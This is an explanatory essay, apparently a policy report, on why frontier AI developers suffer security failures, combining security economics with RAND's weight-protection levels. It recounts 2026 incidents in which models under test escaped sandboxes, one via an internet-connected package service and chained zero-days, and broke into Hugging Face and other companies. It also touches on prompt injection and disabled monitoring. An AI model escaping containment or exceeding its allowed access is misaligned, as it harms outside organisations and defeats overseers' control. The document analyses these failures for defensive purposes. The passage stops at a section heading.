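# Why frontier AI developers have security failures: technical limits, choices and marketing

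## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They warn that their technology could be dangerous. They have also suffered break-ins, leaked their own code and, in 2026, run tests in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. People who follow the field disagree about why these security failures keep happening.

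Two descriptions of one incident show the disagreement. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also used the word "unprecedented", according to Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), by a security engineer who read OpenAI's later technical report, instead described "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". Horatau wrote that OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach one shared component with network access.

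The two readings call for different remedies. If no available measure would have contained the models, the remedy is research, or building such models more slowly. If ordinary good practice would have been enough, the remedy is to change budgets, management and perhaps the law.

### Models, agents and tests

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are roughly tied for the lead, and that the best Chinese models have historically been six months to a year behind.

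A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the output is close to what the developer wants. Training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, by Rescorla's figures, while copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Some developers publish their weights, but the makers of the most capable models keep theirs secret and let customers use the models only through the developer's servers. Anyone who copies the weights can run or retrain the model outside the developer's controls.

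An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. A program around the model sends it the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, the program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Models are less predictable than ordinary software. Their behaviour on new input can surprise even their designers, and Rescorla concludes that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely. The best current practice is to assume that an agent will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended.

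Developers find out what a model can or will do by running evaluations, often before release. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The results matter because many companies have a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules on what protections the company will have in place at each level of model capability. An evaluation that underrates a model can therefore leave it with protections that are too weak. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025.

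Evaluations of agents usually take place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Sandboxes vary in how closed they are. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents running on isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Some of these computers had no internet access, but the agents could still install software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The models escaped through that service by using zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker at the time of the attack.

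Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that limit what a released model will do. Developers often reduce them when measuring dangerous capabilities. This makes sense for refusals, because a model that refuses to attack a test server scores zero whether or not it could have broken in. A developer that relied on that score might release the model with little protection, and an outsider who later persuaded it to comply would discover the capability the test had missed. For this reason, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that block high-risk hacking activity in its products.

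Testers also want evaluations to be realistic. TNW (2026) quoted Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing firm Irregular, who wants them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". TNW noted that Irregular is hardly neutral, since its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. Bengio and colleagues, who have less at stake, say realism matters because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed.

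None of this is a strong reason to switch off monitoring, because an outside monitor doesn't affect the score unless it stops the run. Yet *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that, according to an OpenAI employee who spoke to *TIME*, models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. Without refusals or monitoring, security depends almost entirely on the sandbox. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that in such a test "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model".

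### Three things called security

At an AI company the word "security" covers three jobs, each with a different opponent.

One task of security is to protect model weights and company systems from thieves, spies and the insiders who work for them. Complaints about this protection predate the escapes of 2026. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and described the protection against espionage at some leading developers as "pitiful". RAND, an American research institute, has a scale for the strongest attacker a developer can stop from stealing its weights, from security level 1 (SL1), for amateurs, to SL5, for the most capable states.

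Containment means keeping a company's own models inside the systems where they belong. It includes sandboxes, network limits and monitoring, and the potential adversary is the model, which starts inside those systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company puts more effort into limiting what an agent can do than into having people supervise it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and became less attentive as they got more of them. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That figure counts cases under investigation, so it gives little indication of how many did harm.

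The remaining job is to find and fix flaws in products, and the opponent is anyone who might attack a customer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them could take effect before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed them all with the same kind of change.

An explanation that fits one of these jobs may not fit another. Holding off a determined state may be beyond any company's ability at present, but the Claude Code flaws were not beyond Anthropic's, since it repaired them with simple changes. Containment failures also differ from one another. OpenAI's models needed a zero-day to reach the internet. Anthropic disclosed nine days later that its own models, which had an open connection from the start, had broken into three companies during tests. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models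 hack other companies?* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with the outside firm that set up the sandboxes.

Doing one job better can also make another harder. Anthropic sealed Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Corporate customers then found that their intrusion-detection software could not monitor activity inside it.

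"Security" is also easily confused with "safety". Rescorla writes that, by the usual convention, AI safety concerns misbehaviour without an attacker and AI security concerns misbehaviour that an attacker provokes. On that definition, the Hugging Face incident was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. The two fields also have different standards for a good result. On his blog, Alderson discusses tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. In the best score he cites, attackers given 15 attempts succeed 2% of the time. He refuses to call that "largely solved", which is reasonable from a security standpoint because a real attacker can keep trying.

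### Four explanations

Four explanations for these failures are in circulation.

- A technical limit: no measure available at the time, at a bearable cost, would have prevented the failure.
- A trade-off: the company left out or delayed a known and available protection because of its cost in money, speed or usefulness.
- Neglect: the company left out a known and cheap protection without anyone having weighed the matter.
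- Misleading publicity: the company exaggerates a danger, or presents an ordinary mistake as proof of how powerful its models are, because alarm attracts customers and investors.

Publicity can explain how a company describes a failure, but rarely the failure itself. A trade-off and neglect look the same from outside, because the protection is missing in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to know whether anyone decided to leave it out. A trade-off may also suit only the company. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm that falls on others and so stays out of the company's own calculation. For example, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, but had to clean up its own servers afterwards.

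The same event can have more than one correct explanation. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses other people's arguments about the Hugging Face incident. He notes that the models chained together several zero-days, which no one could have patched in advance. He also notes that an OpenAI team saw an agent misusing the shared service in late May and did nothing. When OpenAI rebuilt that service in July, it did not patch an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. The zero-days look like a technical limit, and the unpatched flaw looks like neglect, or possibly a trade-off.

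OpenAI's own documents explicitly describe a trade-off between security and research. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its network controls before the incident "balanced security and utility" in light of the threat as the company then understood it. Within days of the break-in, the company began to impose stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". The speed of this response suggests that at least some of these controls had been available earlier but would have slowed research.

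Marketing also mixes easily with technical limits and choices, because a true warning can help sell a product. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described a real flaw, which the company had reported to the software's maker, and also invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. The invitation doesn't make the flaw less real, but it gives readers a reason to check whether the announcement's descriptions are accurate.

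A security problem can be both technically hard and underfunded. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that computer security will take years to become good enough for robust containment, but a company could still have spent too little on the parts it could already do. Five weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Nothing in its account suggests that this was impossible in the spring.

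### Who tends to hold which view

Developers tend to blame technical limits for their security failures. The OpenAI employee told Booth, "It's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." But Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Independent security practitioners mostly attribute these failures to neglect or a poor trade-off. Aviv Nahum of Above Security told Axios about "preventable security mistakes". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of nuclear plant systems, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that nuclear operators often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. A panel held by the Institute for Security and Technology agreed that human oversight, patching schedules and policy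 incentives may be weaker links than the models. Some practitioners disagree. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) passed on a tester's finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled at hacking.

AI safety researchers tend to point to both a technical limit and a trade-off. They say that containment will get harder as models improve and that companies are not doing what they already could. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wants stronger containment and doubts that even best practice will be enough. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that developers have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

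Critics of industry hype suspect that publicity is the motive. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move" in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*. He also argued that poor training data is making new models "dumber". That argument is hard to reconcile with models that find flaws unknown to the software's own maker, but his suspicion about motive does not depend on it.

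Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain from their answer. A developer looks better if its failure was unprecedented. Varadarajan, Nahum and Kolochenko all run security companies, and Axios describes a growing market of start-ups selling protection for AI sandboxes. The Center for AI Safety and the AI Policy Network want governments to act, and alarming incidents help their case.

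## How to tell a technical limit from a choice

Many of the people who explain these failures have a stake in the answer, so it helps to have tests that don't depend on who applies them. Since about 2001, economists who study computer security have asked why organisations in general stay insecure when better protection is available. Much of their answer is that a company with good engineers and honest managers can still find it rational to leave itself and other people exposed.

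### Who pays when security fails

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) that incentives matter at least as much to security as better technical measures, which were commonly seen as the solution at the time. He argued that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

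One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, which led to epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, which shows that a security budget is a poor measure of security. A technical limit doesn't easily explain the difference in fraud, since banks on both sides of the Atlantic ran the same kind of machine.

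Two more of Anderson's points apply to AI developers. In markets where the first successful product tends to win everything, he wrote, it is "perfectly rational" to ship early and repair the security later. Buyers also usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security. A Bank of Canada paper, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), similarly finds, using a formal model, that firms spend too little on security when their clients cannot observe it. In the model, either a legal minimum or a rule that makes firms bear their clients' losses would correct this.

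Anderson did not think incentives explained everything. He imagined a large program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw. A defender with 10 million hours will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson put the chance that the defender has found that flaw after a year at 10%. His figures give about 1%, which strengthens his point.

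Anderson saw ways around this apparent technical limit. A single fix can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws, and designers can make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. He doubted that software companies would shrink that part soon, because doing so would make their platforms less attractive to application developers. So part of the attacker's advantage came from a commercial choice.

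### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information if it considers only its own money. Their model has three main ingredients:

- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more than it already does.
- L is the company's own loss from a breach, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks.
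- S(z) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company spends a further amount z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum removes the risk completely. A simple function that behaves this way is

S(z) = v/(az + 1)

where a measures how effective the spending is. The company wants the largest possible gap between the losses it avoids and the money it spends, so it maximises

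(v − S(z))L − z

An extra dollar is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. The cut from one extra dollar is avL/(az + 1)². Setting this equal to 1 gives the best level of spending:

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

As an example with invented numbers, let v = 0.5, a = 0.01 and L = 10,000, with money in millions of dollars. Then avL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the best amount to spend is about $607 million. The remaining risk is 0.5/7.07, or about 7.1%. The company could reduce it further, but each additional million dollars would save it less than a million.

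The 607 is 12% of the 5,000 the company would expect to lose if it did nothing. Gordon and Loeb proved that this share never exceeds 25% for the simple function above, or about 37% for two broader families of functions.

Those ceilings are probably too low for frontier developers. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, because a decision-maker who faces ruin will pay extra to avoid the gamble. They also held the threat fixed, whereas spies choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds rationally, and finds that the defender's best option may be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The example therefore shows whether each factor raises or lowers the best level of spending, but it shouldn't be read as a budget for any real company.

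### Losses that fall on other people

L covers only the company's own losses. If the same breach would cost everyone, including the company, a total of 100,000, the best spending is about 2,136 and the remaining risk is 2.2%.

Spending the additional $1,529 million would reduce everyone's expected loss by about $4,835 million, but the company's own by only about $484 million. A manager who approved the spending would make the company more than a billion dollars worse off. The company therefore chooses to accept about three times the risk that would be best for everyone, even though nobody in this example has lied or misjudged a danger.

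Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on protecting model weights, applies this argument to AI in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it. Nevo adds that competition makes this worse, since a company falls behind its rivals if it is the only one spending heavily on security. The argument also applies outside AI. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the Council of Economic Advisers concluded that such externalities may make it rational for private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity.

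Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave a talk in February 2024 called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that stopping the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that the estimate was rough. He thought commercial incentives might be enough to keep out criminal groups and, at some companies, less determined states, but not the strongest attackers.

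Frontier developers also have a lot to lose from their own security failures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and much of that value presumably rests on models that a thief could copy. Nevo accepts that the incentive to protect intellectual property is strong. The incentive to prevent failures of containment is weaker, because they first harm outsiders such as Hugging Face and affect the developer only through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation.

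### Why low spending proves little

A small security budget doesn't prove that a company is indifferent to security, because under the same formula the best amount to spend can be zero. This happens when a falls below 1/(vL), since even the first dollar spent then saves the company less than a dollar. In the example, the threshold is 0.0002. Below it, the company would do nothing about a 50% risk because the available protection barely works.

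If the protection remains effective, with a at 0.01, but the company's own loss is reduced to less than 200, the best spending is again zero. This company has the same budget as the previous one because other people bear most of the damage, not because the protection works poorly.

Even a substantial budget is ambiguous. A company that spends 607 may have effective tools and a remaining risk of 7%, as above. But 607 is also the best spending when *a* is about 0.00027, and the remaining risk is then 43%.

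The definition of a technical limit refers to protection at a "bearable" cost, which adds a further complication. The table compares effective and weak protection, first counting only the company's loss and then everyone's. All figures are illustrative, with money in millions of dollars and v = 0.5.

| Protection | Loss counted | Best spending | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective (a = 0.01) | Company's own: 10,000 | 607 | 7.1% |
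| Effective (a = 0.01) | Everyone's: 100,000 | 2,136 | 2.2% |
| Weak (a = 0.0001) | Company's own: 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Weak (a = 0.0001) | Everyone's: 100,000 | 12,361 | 22.4% |

With weak protection, it makes financial sense for the company to spend nothing, though for society it would be worth spending over $12 billion to cut the risk by more than half. Anyone who calls such a failure a technical limit therefore needs to say whether they are judging by what is worth spending for the company or for society.

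Large one-off costs widen this disagreement. Gordon and Loeb assumed there were none, but acknowledged that a large enough fixed cost would rule out any investment. Suppose the effective protection in the example only works inside a specially built data centre. Paying for the building would benefit the company up to a price of about $3.7 billion, and society up to about $45.6 billion. Nevo expects the most secure AI data centres to need tens of billions of dollars, and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. The example's invented numbers can't confirm his estimate, but they show how a facility could be worth building for society and still be a bad investment for every individual developer.

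### Four questions about a failure

Since budgets say so little, it is better to look at the particular protection that was missing and ask:

1. Did the protection exist before the failure?
2. Did the company know of the danger?
3. What would the protection have cost?
4. Did the company adopt it within weeks afterwards?

If no suitable protection existed, the failure was a technical limit. If one existed and the company knew of the danger but found the protection too expensive or too slow, it made a trade-off. If a cheap protection existed but nobody considered it, that suggests neglect. Whether the company adopted a protection within weeks is mainly a check on the other answers, because a company can't quickly install something that doesn't exist. Each question has a good objection, which affects how much weight its answer deserves.

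Asking whether a protection existed can be too easy on the critic, because after almost any break-in somebody can name a measure that would have stopped it. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that an attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. New attacks can therefore add to the list of necessary protections, but nothing shortens it. For a measure to count as existing, someone should have described or used it in a comparable setting before the failure, and it should have been capable of stopping what happened. A measure that would have prevented the company from doing its work belongs under cost.

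Hindsight can distort judgments about what a developer knew before a failure. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a classic paper, describes an experiment in which people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along. They also changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. This happened even when the reported outcome was false. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which found that critics had blamed the American commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

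That warning applies to cases such as the OpenAI team that saw an agent misuse a shared service weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The alert looks decisive in hindsight, but how clearly it stood out at the time depends on how many similar alerts the team received and how many of them led to no incident.

But hindsight has a limited effect, and people can partly correct for it. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average likelihood judgements of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. Participants who started with a hindsight judgement lowered it by about ten points when asked to judge as if they did not know the outcome. A shift of that size could make a reasonable decision look doubtful, but wouldn't make an obscure danger look obvious. The best evidence is in documents from before the failure, such as internal warnings,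 risk assessments and the company's own publications. They also help separate a trade-off from neglect, because a trade-off should leave some trace of a decision. If the company had switched off the monitoring that would have informed it of the danger, ignorance is a weak excuse.

It is difficult to judge whether a company should have adopted a security measure by looking at that measure alone. If a company had 300 possible measures on its list and each would have taken two engineers a month, all of them would have taken 50 years of one engineer's time. Nobody knew beforehand which one would matter, though leaving it out seems absurd after a breach. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley argued that ordinary users are often right to ignore security advice, because the advice keeps growing and much of it takes more effort than it saves. The argument excuses companies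 less, because they have specialists to sort through such lists, but a critic should still show why the missing measure deserved a high place on the list at the time. It counts against a company if its competitors already used the measure, or if its own engineers had asked for it.

Besides costing money, strict security also affects employees' daily work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that plans which ignore this effect will lead to more inertia. It recommends that developers identify the improvements they could make now, set dates for them and report on progress. Such lists would make later arguments about cost much easier to settle, because outsiders could see what the company had considered and prioritized.

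Quick adoption of a protection after a failure shows that the protection was available. Whether leaving it out was reasonable depends on what the protection cost and what the company knew at the time, and the company may have learned something from the failure. Suppose the company in the first example had believed its vulnerability was 5%, and a breach persuades it that the true figure is 50%. Its best spending rises from about 124 to 607, so it will introduce new protections within weeks, although its earlier budget was right for what it believed.

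The other problem is that some fixes are for show. Anderson observed that managers often buy security products they know to be second-rate from well-known suppliers to protect themselves from blame. A company under public scrutiny has the same motive. Readers can check whether a new measure would have stopped the original failure, whether the company gives anything up to maintain it, and whether it is still in place some months later. OpenAI's stricter controls after the Hugging Face incident do better than most on the second test, since the company said they slowed its research.

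If a company adopts no new security measure after a failure, it is harder to tell why. It may have no effective measure to adopt, it may have decided that the failure wasn't expensive enough to matter, or it may be waiting for a measure that takes years to build.

### Protections that take years

Some protections didn't exist in the week of a failure because nobody had started building them early enough. In these cases, considering only what was possible that week is misleading.

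The clearest account of such protections is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings, specialised hardware and staff vetting. Security features in AI chips, for example, take years to develop, and a customer can influence them only while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

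If a secure building takes three years to construct, a company that lacks one in 2028 does so because of what it decided in 2025. The company can truthfully say in 2028 that no available measure would have prevented a theft, but its critics can also be right that it chose not to have the building. The four questions still apply, but they have to be asked about the last date on which the company could have started construction.

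The people who publish these lead times generally want the investment to happen. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for example, says that security "can't be bolted on later" and argues for a large national programme. But the more neutral *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, though companies could make some improvements fairly quickly.

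One way to tell a technical limit from a choice is to look at when the companies knew how long the work would take. Ladish was telling audiences in early 2024 that the top level might need five years of research and development, a figure he took from RAND. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions. These people don't necessarily endorse the draft, but their involvement makes it hard for either company to claim that it was unaware of the lead times after March 2026. The developers' own forecasts also count against them. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, the kind of capability that the task force thinks would need the highest level of protection. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level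 5 Taskforce*, that protection will probably arrive too late on the current path.

Delaying security spending can be sensible. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model over several periods and finds that an expected change in technology can reduce the best level of spending today. AI may be such a change, since models that find and repair software flaws should make it cheaper to secure old code. This is a reasonable argument for postponing some software work, but a much weaker one for postponing work on buildings and chips, where the main constraint is time and any delay in starting pushes back completion.

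Preparing for the strictest rules is also a different burden from operating under them. Nevo proposes developing the tools first and deciding later whether to use them, which he says would not in itself slow AI progress. A developer that rejected full protection as too slow could still have paid for designs, prototypes and early work with chip makers. It would need a separate reason to justify having done none of this.

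Developers do not control all of these decisions. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to protect against the strongest states without government help. Chip makers decide which features to build, although large customers can pressure them. Some problems might have remained no matter how early the work began. The draft describes reliably detecting malicious material in training data as an open research problem, and expresses uncertainty about whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

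## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer cannot recall its model's weights once they are stolen, so it has to prevent the theft. The four questions have their clearest answers for weight theft, because experts have published a detailed list of protections and said which attackers each set should stop.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo's 2024 report for RAND, focuses on weights partly because they are easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's design and leave with it, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read all of them.

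Training techniques are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In a follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that protected its weights perfectly could therefore still lose much of its lead if its techniques leaked.

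### How RAND built its scale

Nevo's team interviewed about 30 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier developers and six national security officials. With their help, the team listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system, for example by finding a less protected copy
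- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment
- entering buildings
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening staff

Most of these methods are publicly known to have been used against real targets. The team included a few others because several experts said that states use them in secret, a claim readers can't verify.

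The team then divided attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources. Experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class against an ordinary technology company with basic security. Each protection first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for states, so protections against those eight appear only at SL4 and SL5.

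| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Most moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted access, barriers to copying, an insider-threat programme, constant monitoring |
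| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, only approved software, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, address different operations, which may come from the same state. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but they give top priority to only a handful, the kind SL5 addresses. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these top-priority operations.

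RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 25% at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and about 0.4% at SL5. These figures assume the layers are independent, and one administrator with authority over all eight would undo most of the benefit.

A company can have excellent software security and still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy. Its security level therefore depends on its weakest area, and having several SL4 protections isn't enough to reach SL4.

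The lower half of the scale is more reliable than the upper half. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about what it would take to stop states. Some thought the SL3 protections would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What holds each protection back

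RAND grouped its protections by the attackers they are meant to stop. Grouping them by what prevents a company from adopting them makes it easier to tell a technical limit from a choice.

| Main obstacle | Protections | RAND level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management attention and ordinary spending | Hardware security keys; weights only on central, monitored servers; outside security reviews | SL2 |
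| Management attention and ordinary spending | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; approval by two people; an insider-threat programme | SL3 |
| Management attention and ordinary spending | Limits on outgoing data, enforced by the network | A step towards SL4 |
| Slower research | Only approved software near the weights; isolated weight storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; a ban on unauthorised devices | SL4 |
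| Slower research | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | SL5 |
| Years of work or government help | Chips that protect the weights during use; secure buildings; trusted hardware suppliers; government-standard staff vetting; classified threat intelligence | SL4 and SL5 |

Any frontier developer could adopt some protections now. One is to require employees to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password insufficient on its own. Another is to give fewer people access to the weights, which reduces both the number of potential insider threats and the number of accounts an outsider could take over. In 2024 RAND named eight urgent priorities, including central storage, fewer authorised people and an insider-threat programme, and judged that companies could achieve most of them within about a year.

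Later evidence supports that judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had begun limiting outgoing data, controlling the software on employees' devices and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's scale to training techniques, found that the first two levels impose little burden on daily work and that a company could probably reach the third within a recognisable corporate structure.

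Limiting how fast servers can send data out makes model weights harder to steal, because the files are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. If the servers could send out only one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which would give monitors time to notice.

But a limit on outgoing data can interfere with legitimate use as a company tightens it or gains customers. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of text each second. A service that sends 100,000 replies at once, each at 50 words per second, needs about 240 megabits per second. A thief who could use that whole allowance could copy the weights in about nine hours. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience,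 while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

**Protections that slow research.** RAND says that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Removing access for people who don't need the weights does little to slow research, but some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights reduces the conflict between security and productivity, but doesn't remove it.

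Isolating model weights would change researchers' daily work considerably. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no outside connections and, within it, sealed enclaves that hold the weights. Training, answering queries and studying a model's internal workings would all take place in an enclave, where only tested and signed code could run. Researchers would have to wait for approval before trying a new idea on the weights.

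Each enclave would also have to fit in a single building. Larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say this may rule out training one model across several sites. Exchanging one terabyte a day would take about 93 megabits per second, far above the limit of one megabit per second used above.

Full isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model. RAND concluded that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and its SL5 benchmark makes an exception to isolation for models in commercial use. A developer that sells access to its best model must therefore keep at least one copy less isolated than the rest. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that when a developer is close to automating AI research, its models might be worth more inside the company than as a product. The conflict would then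 be smaller.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates, gives some evidence about how isolation affects productivity. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, but it did not say how large the loss was. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given physical security less attention, "in favor of other work".

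Some protections need years or government help, and hardware is the clearest case. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of a chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the server cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attack.

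Other obstacles lie outside the technology industry. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish pointed out that hiring laws limit how closely a company can screen applicants. He added that commercial testers cannot fully imitate a foreign state because they are not allowed to plant spies in the company, threaten people or compromise a supplier's products. Nevo's proposal for IFP, an American think tank, would therefore have US intelligence and military agencies test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. Developers also lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

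Some protections face more than one obstacle. A secure building takes years to construct and then slows the people who work in it. A company waiting for better chips can partly work around the lack of them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing only a fixed set of operations on the chips, after checking that no combination of those operations can leak data. This needs no help from the chip maker but may complicate the company's engineering.

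### Where developers stand

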